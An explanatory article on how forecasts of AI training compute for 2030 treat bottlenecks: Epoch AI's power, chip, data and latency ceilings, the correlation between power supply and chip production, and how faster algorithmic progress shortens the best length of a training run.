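# How bottleneck parameters depend on one another in forecasts of AI training compute

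## How a compute forecast turns bottlenecks into numbers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The totals are so large that forecasters write them in powers of ten, so 2e25 FLOP means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. AI developers have multiplied the compute of their largest training runs by four or five every year for more than a decade, mostly because bigger runs have produced more capable models. To predict how long this growth can last, forecasters estimate how much of each input to a run (chips, electricity, data, time) a developer could obtain by some date, then convert each amount into FLOP.

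Nobody knows those amounts exactly, and they do not vary independently. An investment boom would fund both power plants and chip factories. A shortage of chips would lead developers to train for longer on the ones they had. How a forecaster treats such dependence can change both the central figure and the width of the range around it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, published a forecast for 2030 in August 2024. It is a useful example because Epoch published its assumptions about dependence alongside the results.

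### What the figure counts

Epoch AI also keeps a database of more than 3,700 AI models. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces the database's definition of training compute as the FLOP used in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, plus the FLOP used in fine-tuning afterwards. This definition excludes experiments and abandoned attempts, which can change how models compare. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included.

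The definition also does not distinguish between number formats. Nvidia's H100, the field's standard reference chip, performs about 1e15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 on less precise 8-bit numbers. The database counts both kinds of operation equally, so the same FLOP figure can represent different amounts of hardware time.

Training compute alone does not measure a model's performance, because better methods reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters call this a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain since some base year. If a developer uses four times last year's FLOP, and this year's methods need only a third of the FLOP for any given result, effective compute has risen twelvefold. The efficiency multiplier is uncertain. Epoch AI puts it at "several times" a year, but the estimates it collected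 range from about 1.1 to 300. The 2030 forecast is for training compute, without this adjustment.

### Two identities

A chip has a peak speed, in operations per second. In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips, and the fraction of peak speed that it achieves is its utilisation. Multiply by the number of chips and by the run length, the time from the start of training to the end, and the total follows:

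training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × run length

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI's running example, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. At full 16-bit speed, each chip performs about 1e15 operations per second, so together they would have performed 16,000 × 1e15 × 6.2e6, or about 1e26, operations. The real total was about 4e25, so utilisation was around 40%.

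The electrical version takes one more step. An H100 needs about 1,700 watts at peak, counting its share of the cooling, networking and other equipment, so the number of chips that a site can run is its power supply divided by 1,700 watts. A watt is a joule per second. A chip that performs 1e15 operations a second on 1,700 watts therefore performs about 5.9e11 operations per joule. Substitute both into the formula above and the chips drop out:

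training compute = power × operations per joule × utilisation × run length

Llama's cluster needed 27 megawatts, and 27e6 × 5.9e11 × 0.4 × 6.2e6 again comes to 4e25, because this is the same quantity with the hardware measured in watts instead of chips. The 5.9e11 is operations per joule, the hardware's energy efficiency. Efficiency per dollar is a separate measure and has improved faster. In the 2024 forecast, it doubles every two years, while energy efficiency doubles every three.

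A forecaster can also use the power identity in reverse to find how much power a future run would need. Epoch AI considered a run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030, which is 5,000 times Llama's compute. It expected chips to perform four times as many operations per joule, the move to 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times Llama's power. That is about 6 gigawatts, or around six times what the largest aluminium smelters draw. Training for longer spreads the same energy over more days, so it reduces the grid connection a developer needs without making the run more efficient.

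### Four ceilings

A compute ceiling is the largest training run that one resource would allow by a given date if all other resources were plentiful. Epoch AI calculated four such ceilings for 2030.

For power, it started from about 40 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and assumed growth of 15% a year, to 90 gigawatts. Non-AI computing would take 60 of those. Of the remaining 30, the best-supplied company might hold a third and use 80% of its share for a single run. That is 26% of the AI total, or 8 gigawatts. At the efficiency and run length of the 6-gigawatt example, this would support a run of about 3e29 FLOP. The width of the final range reflects uncertainty about the growth rates and starting capacities. The calculation assumes that a developer can link data centres in different regions into one run. A single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts would allow 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP.

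The chip ceiling depends on two manufacturing bottlenecks: the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory, and the supply of the fast memory itself. Both were expanding at rates that suggested chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year. In the median case, one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a training run, meaning chips with the combined speed of 100 million H100s. That would allow a run of 9e29 FLOP.

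Data works differently because the amount of data affects compute twice, directly and through the size of the model. A common rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to use 20 tokens (word fragments, or their equivalent in images and video) for each of a model's parameters. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6 × (D / 20) × D, or 0.3 × D², FLOP. Squaring D widens the uncertainty, so a fifty-fold range in tokens becomes a 2,500-fold range in FLOP.

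The fourth ceiling is latency, the minimum time a model needs to process each batch of training data. Each batch has to pass through the model's layers in sequence, and the next batch cannot start until the model has been updated on the last. Extra chips do not remove this minimum. Larger batches help up to a point, after which they bring little further benefit.

| Resource | Supply for one run in 2030 | Ceiling in FLOP |
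|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | minimum time per batch | 3e30 to 1e32 |

A training run needs all four resources at once, so the one with the lowest ceiling limits the run's size and is the binding constraint. If power allows 3e29 FLOP and chips allow 9e29, doubling the power supply doubles the largest possible run, but doubling chip production doesn't change it. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2e29 FLOP, some 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power the most likely constraint and chips the next. The ranges for the resources overlap a good deal, so chips would be the binding constraint if electricity were abundant and chip packaging capacity grew slowly. The forecast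 covers what is feasible and mostly leaves aside whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that such a cluster costs.

### Where the ranges come from

The ranges come from Monte Carlo simulation. A forecaster assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input. A computer then draws one value at random from each distribution, puts the values through the formula, and repeats this thousands of times. If power and run length were the only inputs, one draw might pair 5 gigawatts with eight months, which makes 40 gigawatt-months, and the next might pair 20 gigawatts with three months, which makes 60. After 10,000 draws, the forecaster sorts the results from lowest to highest. The 5,000th is the median, and the 80% interval runs from the 1,000th to the 9,000th, leaving a 10% chance of a lower result and a 10% chance of a higher one.

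Epoch AI chose a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for each input and fitted a flexible curve to them. It based the percentiles on evidence where there was any, and otherwise on what it calls "guesses and intuitions". The results span several orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The interval for the power ceiling is 2 orders of magnitude wide, and the one for chips is about 1.7.

A forecaster who draws inputs at random must also decide whether a high value for one should make a high value for another more likely. Rank correlation, or Spearman's rho, measures this tendency on a scale from -1 to 1 by comparing orderings. Suppose data-centre power grows at 10, 15, 20 and 30% a year in four simulated futures, and chip production grows at 35, 50, 45 and 90% in the same four. The futures rank in the same order on both inputs except that the middle two are swapped, so rho is 0.8. If the orders matched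 exactly, rho would be 1. Inputs drawn independently have a rho near zero over many draws.

The assumed correlation matters even when a forecast multiplies only two inputs. In a simple example, each input has a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale and an 80% interval one order of magnitude wide. If the inputs are independent, high values of one are often offset by low values of the other, and the product's 80% interval is about 1.4 orders of magnitude wide, a factor of 26 from end to end. With a correlation of 1, it is 2 orders of magnitude wide, a factor of 100. With a correlation of -1, the inputs cancel and the product does not vary. Epoch AI assigned correlations to nine pairs of inputs. Such correlations affect the lowest of several ceilings as well as the product of several inputs.

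### Inputs that two ceilings share

The power and chip ceilings would move together even if all nine of those correlations were zero, because both are calculated from utilisation and run length. Both also depend on the developer's share of supply, which is used to work out how much power and how many chips the developer has. Epoch AI used a single estimate of that share, 26% with a range of 16% to 40%, for both chips and electricity. It based the estimate on chip holdings at the start of 2024, when Google had perhaps 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million. Both ceilings are proportional to run length, so they are 4.5 times as high in a simulated future with nine-month runs as in an otherwise identical one with two-month runs. The latency ceiling also rises, because a longer run has time for more batches.

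The inputs that the two ceilings share give an estimate of their correlation. The range for run length, two to nine months, is 0.65 orders of magnitude wide, and the range for the share is 0.4 wide. When independent inputs multiply, their variances add on the logarithmic scale, so the shared part of the variance is 0.65² + 0.4², or about 0.6. Dividing this by the product of the two ceilings' own widths, 2 × 1.7, gives a correlation of a little under 0.2, and shared uncertainty about utilisation would raise it somewhat. This is only approximate, since the published widths already include the assumed correlations and the power model has some extra steps. Still, a forecaster who simulated the two ceilings separately and combined them as if they were unrelated would be making an error, even before accounting for investment booms.

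Utilisation, run length and share appear in both the power and chip identities, so they cancel when one is divided by the other and don't affect which ceiling is lower. That depends on whether the available power can run the available chips. In the median case, 100 million H100s at 1,700 watts each would need 170 gigawatts, or just over 40 after a fourfold gain in efficiency, while the central estimate of the power for one run was 8 gigawatts. Longer runs would raise the total FLOP but would not change that gap.

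### The trend in late 2026

The headline figure of 2e29 FLOP also happened to match the existing trend. The largest training runs by mid-2024 had used about 5e25 FLOP, and six more years of growth at 4x a year gives 2e29. Two years later, the record is still close to that trend. The highest estimate in the database is about 9.4e26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Our World in Data. Growth of 4x a year from August 2024 gives about 9e26 for that month. Reaching 2e29 by the summer of 2030 would take slightly less than 4x a year from that release.

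Training compute has not grown smoothly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP. That was far above the trend line at the time, so the record has not quite doubled in the fourteen months since. Fitted growth rates depend on the period and the set of models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, while Epoch AI puts the rate for AI models since 2010 at 4.4x a year.

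These are mostly outside estimates, and their error bands are wide. Our World in Data gives the database's 90% bounds as a factor of 3 either way for entries labelled "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". About half of the notable models, including many recent leading ones, have no figure. For GPT-6 Astra, knowing which chips were used allows a partial check. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, which can perform about 2.5e15 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would need about 110 days to reach 9.4e26 FLOP, which is plausible.

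The record does not describe every leading model, either. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports the statement, in which he also credited algorithms with many recent gains. Outsiders had guessed higher. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov halved an earlier estimate of the hardware behind the Claude Opus 4 models, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

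Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up from 2025, projected growth of 2.3x a year in the installed capacity of leading AI chips, against 4x to 5x for the largest runs. Growth rates multiply in the same way as the terms of the chip identity, so the other terms must make up the difference. Longer runs have contributed about 1.4x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Together with 2.3x that makes 3.2x, and the remaining 1.2x to 1.6x a year must come from better utilisation, a larger share of the world's chips for the biggest run, or the switch to 8-bit numbers. The share had plenty of room to grow in 2025, when one frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity, a tenth of what the 2024 forecast allowed for. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the top developers may hold a much larger share of global compute within a few years, after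 which their growth would depend more directly on how fast the industry can make chips.

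## Why power supply and chip production move together

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI assumed a rank correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data-centre power and growth in chip production, reasoning that large investments in chips would bring large investments in power. The two are also linked because chips need electricity to run, and their energy efficiency determines how much each one needs. However, factories and grid connections take different amounts of time to build, so chip production and power supply can grow at different rates for years.

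### One budget for both

An H100 costs about $30,000 and needs 1,700 watts, so $1 billion of H100s (about 33,000 chips) needs 57 megawatts. Newer chips cost more and perform more operations, but the watts consumed per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), because operations per watt and operations per dollar have improved at about the same rate. A company that doubles its chip budget therefore needs about twice as much new power.

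Powering a cluster costs much less than buying its chips. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that gas plants for a cluster of H100s would cost $1,500 to $4,000 per chip to build and about $2,000 per chip to run, a total of at most 20% of the chip's price. It expected that share to reach 40% by 2030. A developer that can raise the money for the chips can probably afford the power plants too.

In 2026 the large chip buyers were paying for power directly. SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports that Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of "behind-the-meter" generation, which supplies a site without going through the grid. Google was installing 930 megawatts of gas turbines at one campus and 900 megawatts of fuel cells at another. SemiAnalysis also found that utilities often require grid customers to provide deposits or letters of credit, or to sign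 take-or-pay contracts, which make them pay for generation whether or not they use it.

Cloud companies' plans also influence spending on chip factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips, planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. Chief executive C.C. Wei said he had spent three or four months questioning cloud companies about their demand and finances before settling on that figure (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By July, TSMC had raised the plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

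A loss of confidence in AI would cut spending on both chips and power. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum in October 2026 listed funding among the obstacles to building data centres, alongside power, construction speed and immature technology. Within a fixed budget, however, more spending on power leaves less for chips, which lowers the correlation slightly. If the cost of power rose from 20% to 40% of the cost of the chips, a fixed budget would buy 14% fewer chips. Budgets have been changing by far more than that. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

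### Idle chips

Chips and power are complements, so each is worth more when the other is plentiful. The cost of an imbalance falls mainly on whoever owns the chips. Epoch AI found that leading chips stay in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after release. Spread over four years, the price of an H100 is about $20 a day, whether or not the chip is running. Running it takes 41 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about $3.50 at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres were paying in 2024. An owner would therefore gain from paying several times the usual price for power to run idle chips, but would do better not to buy chips with no prospect of powering them.

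Buyers and manufacturers both try to avoid holding unused chips. Amazon typically buys servers only "a few months" before a data centre opens (Bryant 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*). TSMC's Wei told analysts in July that the company was checking the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips would not end up in inventory. If enough sites fall behind schedule, chip orders fall, and eventually so does investment in chip factories. A chip shortage also weakens demand for power, because a company that can't fill a new building has less reason to pay for its grid connection.

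Past data on chip sales are hard to interpret because, over time, sales cannot much exceed the smaller of what factories can make and what buyers can power. Suppose chip factories could expand by 80% a year for a decade, while the power for new data centres grew by 20% in some years and 60% in others. Chip sales would follow the power almost exactly, even though the rate at which factories could expand never varied. Forecasters mostly observe sales, but a compute ceiling depends on capacity, so a correlation estimated from sales would exaggerate how closely the power and chip ceilings move together.

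A power shortage can also increase demand for new chips. Bryant cites a suggestion from the research firm BloombergNEF that companies waiting for new sites could replace old chips at existing sites with Nvidia's latest. Nvidia's B200 performs about three times as many operations per watt as the A100 from 2020, so an owner who replaced every A100 in a 100-megawatt building could about triple its output on the same power supply. The replacement would require many new chips and leave the old ones without power.

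Chip factories also need electricity. When an analyst asked in January whether TSMC took data centres' power supply into account, Wei replied that his first worry was electricity in Taiwan, which the company needs in order to expand. A power shortage there could therefore limit chip production directly, but Taiwan's grid is separate from those that supply American data centres.

### Counting chips in gigawatts

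Energy efficiency lets us compare the power and chip forecasts in the same unit. Epoch AI expected efficiency to improve fourfold by 2030. It based this on a trend of 1.28x a year in operations per watt, which compounds to 4.4x over six years, and rounded down. One H100-equivalent in 2030 would then need 425 watts instead of 1,700. The table applies this figure to the published ranges for a single training run.

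| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power available | 2 GW | 8 GW | 45 GW |
| H100-equivalents it could run | 5 million | 19 million | 106 million |
| H100-equivalents available | 20 million | 100 million | 400 million |
| Power they would need | 8.5 GW | 42 GW | 170 GW |

In the central case, the chips need about five times the 8 gigawatts of available power. That power would not quite run even 20 million chips, the low estimate, and running the central number would take 45 gigawatts, the high estimate for power. If the two supplies varied independently, each with a lognormal distribution, chips would be scarcer than power in only about one in six simulations.

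The ceilings of 3e29 FLOP for power and 9e29 FLOP for chips assume different run lengths, which makes them look closer together than they are. The power figure comes from a worked example with a 216-day run, three times as long as Llama 3.1's. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilisation, 100 million H100-equivalents would reach 9e29 FLOP in about 130 days. In the same time, 8 gigawatts would allow only 1.7e29 FLOP, so the gap is again fivefold.

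Part of the gap exists because the chip estimate covers world production, while the power estimate covers only the United States. If the United States had half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, a developer that could use sites anywhere might have 16 gigawatts instead of 8.

The power requirement also depends on how fast chips become more efficient. The assumed rate of 1.28x a year describes a broad set of chips, while Epoch AI now estimates roughly 1.4x for leading ones. Data centre growth supports the higher figure. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, and its *AI energy use* reports that power capacity has doubled every ten. These rates are 3.3x and 2.3x a year, which implies that efficiency improved by 1.4x a year. OpenAI's figures imply a rate of 1.3x, since Epoch AI estimates that its power capacity tripled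 in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. If efficiency improved by 1.4x a year for six years, the 100 million H100-equivalents would need 23 gigawatts instead of 42.

However, a developer's whole stock of chips is less efficient than its newest ones. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an installed total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which needs more than 10 gigawatts. Before cooling and other overheads, that is around 670 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for an H100. The average installed chip was therefore hardly more efficient than an H100, three years after the H100's release. If the chips in use in 2030 were a little over a year old on average, the 42 gigawatts would become 55 to 60.

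If the comparison uses worldwide power and the faster efficiency trend, 16 gigawatts are available and the chips need 23, so most of the gap disappears. If it uses American power and an ageing stock of chips, 8 gigawatts are available and the chips need nearly 60. The check therefore can't establish the size of the mismatch, but power is the scarcer resource in both cases.

### Separate ceilings

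Calculating the two ceilings separately is defensible. Each ceiling assumes the other resource is plentiful, so both resources can support a run at the lower ceiling. On this view, 100 million chips and 8 gigawatts don't contradict each other, and the extra chips don't affect the result.

The defence works only if each estimate is independent of the other resource, and these were not. Epoch AI based its power figures on the growth that utilities and analysts expected, and noted that this made them "arguably conservative" as estimates of what was feasible. Utilities expect data centres to use more power when they expect their customers to install more chips, so the power estimate contains a guess about chips, apparently a low one. The chip estimate, in turn, seems to assume ample power. If 100 million H100-equivalents are 26% of the world's stock, the whole stock is about 385 million and needs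 more than 160 gigawatts at 425 watts each. TSMC and the memory makers would be unlikely to keep expanding at that pace if their customers had only a fraction of that power.

Adding a correlation cannot fix the mismatch between the median forecasts, in which the chips need five times the available power. It makes high draws for power coincide more often with high draws for chips but leaves both medians unchanged. To make the forecasts consistent, a forecaster has to change at least one median, for example by raising the power estimate to allow for what chip buyers would pay or by lowering chip production to match the power.

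The error is largest when a forecaster asks what would happen if the power constraint eased. If the power and chip ceilings are calculated separately, five times as much power would allow a run five times as large before chips became limiting. But if chip factories had expanded only in line with the expected power supply, few chips would be spare, and the run could grow only slightly until the factories caught up.

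### A projection from demand

In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation for the power industry, projected that the largest training run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030 if compute kept growing.

Training compute grows by 4x to 5x a year, leading chips perform about 1.4x as many operations per watt each year, and runs get 10% to 20% longer. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and run length, using the middle of each range, gives growth in power demand of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8x a year. The power drawn by the largest runs had grown by 2.2x a year, to more than 100 megawatts. The projected range of 2.2x to 2.9x a year includes both rates.

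The new range of 4 to 16 gigawatts falls within the earlier range of 2 to 45, but this is weak confirmation because the earlier range estimated supply and the new one estimates demand. Epoch AI and EPRI did not model in detail whether the power would be available, but they did find that more than 100 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide, and more than 50 in the United States, was plausible by 2030. The US figure is well above the 30 gigawatts in the 2024 forecast. A developer with 26% of 50 gigawatts could put 13 gigawatts into a single run, which is in the upper part of the demand range.

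### Different building times

More money produces more chips within months if the factories have spare capacity. According to Epoch AI, manufacturers make the processor about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and package it with its memory about 8 weeks before. In 2025 there was little spare capacity in packaging or memory. The four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Packaging capacity can grow fairly quickly. TSMC's rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000 during 2025. New fabs, however, take two to three years. Wei said in January that TSMC's investment in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, with large increases in 2028 and 2029.

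Power has a wider range of lead times. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that developers could build a gas or solar plant in under two years but that a transmission line typically took ten. Fortune reported in 2025 that a large data centre waits about three years for electricity in most of the United States and up to seven in the part of northern Virginia that the utility Dominion serves. New power plants also wait longer to connect to the grid than they used to. The median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to the magazine Works in Progress. On-site gas generation avoids the wait for a grid connection, but data-centre demand has created a backlog of turbine orders, Latitude Media reports.

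Suppose investors had doubled their spending on AI at the start of 2026. Packaging capacity might have grown by 2027, and new fabs might have opened by 2028 or 2029. A grid connection requested at the same time would arrive in 2029 in most states and perhaps not until 2033 in northern Virginia. The extra money would raise chip production in 2027 but hardly raise grid power, and by 2030 it would have raised both. The correlation between chip production and power supply therefore depends on the forecast's horizon. A correlation that suits a six-year forecast is probably too high for a one- or two-year forecast.

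Planning can close some of this gap. Cloud companies told Wei that they had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier, so the electricity they were using in 2026 partly reflected decisions from about 2020. But Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using the result. That leaves more time for chip and power plans to diverge.

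### Which was scarcer in 2026?

The cloud companies told Wei that silicon from TSMC was their bottleneck and that he should not worry about anything else. They had a motive to say this because they wanted him to build more factories, but he also checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems himself and found no problem. In July he called the gap between demand and supply "very big" and said packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Memory was also short, and according to Epoch AI it was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) described memory and packaging bottlenecks as still growing in June.

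Others were finding it harder to get power. The investor Tunguz quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as speaking in October 2025 of "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Nadella lacked "warm shells", or finished buildings with power, so construction was part of the problem. Fortune reported the next month that data centres in Santa Clara, California, were standing empty for lack of electricity. Oracle's Larry Ellison said that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could grow to up to 20 buildings, but The Information reported that the grid could supply only eight of them for the time being. Those eight were due to reach 1.2 gigawatts by mid-2026. According to Epoch AI, 0.3 gigawatts was operating in April.

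By October 2026, Morgan Stanley analysts believed that manufacturers were making more chips than data centres could house. They expected US data centres to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than the chips sold in that period would need, Bryant reports. This forecast assumes that chip sales continue as planned. If buyers cut their orders because they could not power the chips, much of the shortfall would never appear as idle chips. Bryant also cites a count by the market-intelligence firm Currence, which found that half of the large data-centre projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground.

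These accounts are compatible. A company that secured power years ago can be short of chips while another has chips but no building to put them in. Wei heard mostly from the largest cloud companies, which had planned ahead, whereas first-time developers are building almost half of the planned US capacity, according to BloombergNEF figures that Bryant cites. We would also expect simultaneous shortages because power and chips are complements, and companies keep adding whichever one is limiting them until the other becomes the limit.

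Figures for installed power can't settle the question either. Epoch AI estimated that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. It added up the chips' rated power and multiplied by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other overheads. This counts a chip in a warehouse the same as one in use, so the figure measures the power that chips need, whether or not they have it. Counting data centres avoids this problem, and the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 20.4 gigawatts between them. But the list leaves out many sites, so the gap of about 10 gigawatts doesn't show that chips are idle.

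Power and chips have both grown faster than the 2024 forecast implied. In its central path, US AI power grows 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, reaching less than 10 gigawatts at the end of 2026. In *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) describe SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast of more than 28 gigawatts of demand by 2026 as very accurate. For chips, steady growth from about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 385 million at the end of 2030 would have given about 10 million by the end of 2025, but the actual total was above 15 million.

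An investment boom larger than Epoch AI expected would explain both results. One episode can't show whether 0.5 is the right correlation, but it suggests that the central estimate for power was too low, and by more than the estimate for chips.

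## Why the length of a training run depends on the pace of progress

A developer that cannot get more chips or power can still increase training compute by training for longer. But a long run commits the developer to the chips and methods available when it started, while rivals that start later get better ones. This disadvantage is larger when chips and algorithms improve faster, so a forecaster has reason to link run length to the pace of progress.

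### When to start

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out the trade-off in choosing when to start training for a developer with a fixed budget and deadline. The developer buys all its chips on the day training starts. If it waits, each dollar buys more computing speed, but less time remains to train before the deadline.

Let S be the start and T the deadline, both in years, so that the run length L is T − S. Hardware price-performance, the operations per second that a dollar buys, grows exponentially:

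H(S) = H₀ × e^(g_H × S)

Here g_H is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 1.35x a year, for example, g_H is ln 1.35, or 0.30. Over the whole run, each dollar yields H(S) × (T − S) operations. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

H(S) × [g_H × (T − S) − 1] = 0, so L = 1/g_H

We can reach the same answer by considering a delay of one day. The delay makes the chips faster by a fraction g_H/365 and shortens the run by a fraction 1/(365 × L). As long as L is greater than 1/g_H, the gain exceeds the loss and the developer should wait. At L = 1/g_H the two are equal. This answer doesn't depend on the budget, the current price of chips or the date of the deadline.

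Better algorithms add a second reason to wait. If the developer has to settle on a training method at the start, and methods improve at a logarithmic rate g_S, then the quantity to maximise is effective compute. Its growth with a later start is g_H + g_S, and the best length becomes

L = 1/(g_H + g_S)

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues took g_H to be 0.281 a year, because price-performance had doubled every 2.46 years. They took g_S to be 0.541 a year, because the compute needed for a given result in image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years. The two rates sum to 0.822, so the best length is 1/0.822 = 1.22 years, or 14.6 months. If better hardware were the only reason to wait, the best length would be about 3.6 years.

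They regarded these lengths as upper limits. Uncertainty about future progress makes it risky to commit money to one long project. Developers that rent chips can wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent many at once. Long runs also break down. When Meta trained its OPT model on 128 servers, it could not keep the run going for more than a day or two at a time.

### Faster progress, shorter runs

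The estimate of algorithmic progress has risen since 2022, and the limit on run length has fallen with it. Emberson and Edelman (2025) updated the calculation for Epoch AI in *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, using growth of 1.35x a year in price-performance and 3x a year in algorithmic efficiency. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.30 and 1.10, so the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

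Most of that uncertainty comes from the pace of algorithmic progress, for which Epoch AI gives a range of 2x to 6x a year. If the pace of hardware progress is held constant, the best length for a training run falls from 12.1 months at 2x to 5.7 months at 6x. Varying hardware progress across its range of 1.25x to 1.47x a year only shortens the best length from 9.1 months to 8.1.

More recent figures point to the shorter end. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, which would reduce the 8.6 months to 8.0. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 6x a year, and the two estimates together give 5.5 months. Progress may have sped up again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's data on how well 13 of its models predict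 a fixed sample of unseen code. The prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute also reduces this error, so the figure can't be converted directly into a value for g_S. But if algorithms were improving 10x a year, the best length would be about 4.4 months.

A developer that misses the best length by a few months loses little. At the 2025 rates, a one-year run yields 94% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run with the same budget and deadline, and a three-month run yields 67%. The loss grows as the run gets further from the best length and as progress speeds up. If algorithms improve 6x a year, the one-year run yields only 70% of the best result. Because the loss is gradual, 8.6 months is a soft limit rather than an exact cutoff for every run.

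If algorithmic progress speeds up from 2x to 6x a year, the best run length roughly halves, so a given stock of chips performs about half as many operations in a run. After one year, though, algorithms are three times as efficient as they would have been at the slower pace, which more than makes up for the shorter run. The faster pace should therefore lower a forecast of training compute and raise a forecast of effective compute.

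### Rising budgets and new chips

Budgets have been growing too, which gives a developer another reason to wait if it has to buy all its chips at the start. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that spending grew at a logarithmic rate g_I of 1.03, or 2.8x a year. With this rate added to the other two, the best length is 6.5 months at 2022 values.

However, a developer can save a model partway through training and resume on a larger cluster. The developer can then spend money that arrives during the run on chips for the same run, and so can start early and still use the larger budget. If algorithms did not improve, budget growth would not affect the best training length, which would return to 1/g_H, about 3.6 years.

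With improving algorithms, budget growth matters again. Chips that the developer adds in the sixth month still run the method it chose before the first. The faster the budget grows, the more of the run's computation happens late, on a method that has had time to become outdated. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026. Their condition for the best length, slightly rearranged, is

(g_H + g_S) × L + [g_S × g_I / g²] × [e^(g × L) − 1 − g × L] = 1, where g = g_H + g_I

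Without the second term, this equation is the earlier formula. The second term is positive when algorithms are improving and budgets are growing, so L must be smaller than in that formula. The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but solving it numerically with the 2022 values gives an L of 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 months for a fixed budget.

The table compares these cases. The 2025 column uses the rates from Emberson and Edelman's update. For budgets, it uses 3.5x a year, Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training costs.

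| What improves or grows | Chips added during the run? | Best length, 2022 rates | Best length, 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 43 months | 40 months |
| Hardware and budget | Yes | 43 months | 40 months |
| Hardware and algorithms | No | 14.6 months | 8.6 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | Yes | 10.2 months | 6.4 months |
| Hardware and budget | No | 9.1 months | 7.7 months |
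| Hardware, algorithms and budget | No | 6.5 months | 4.5 months |

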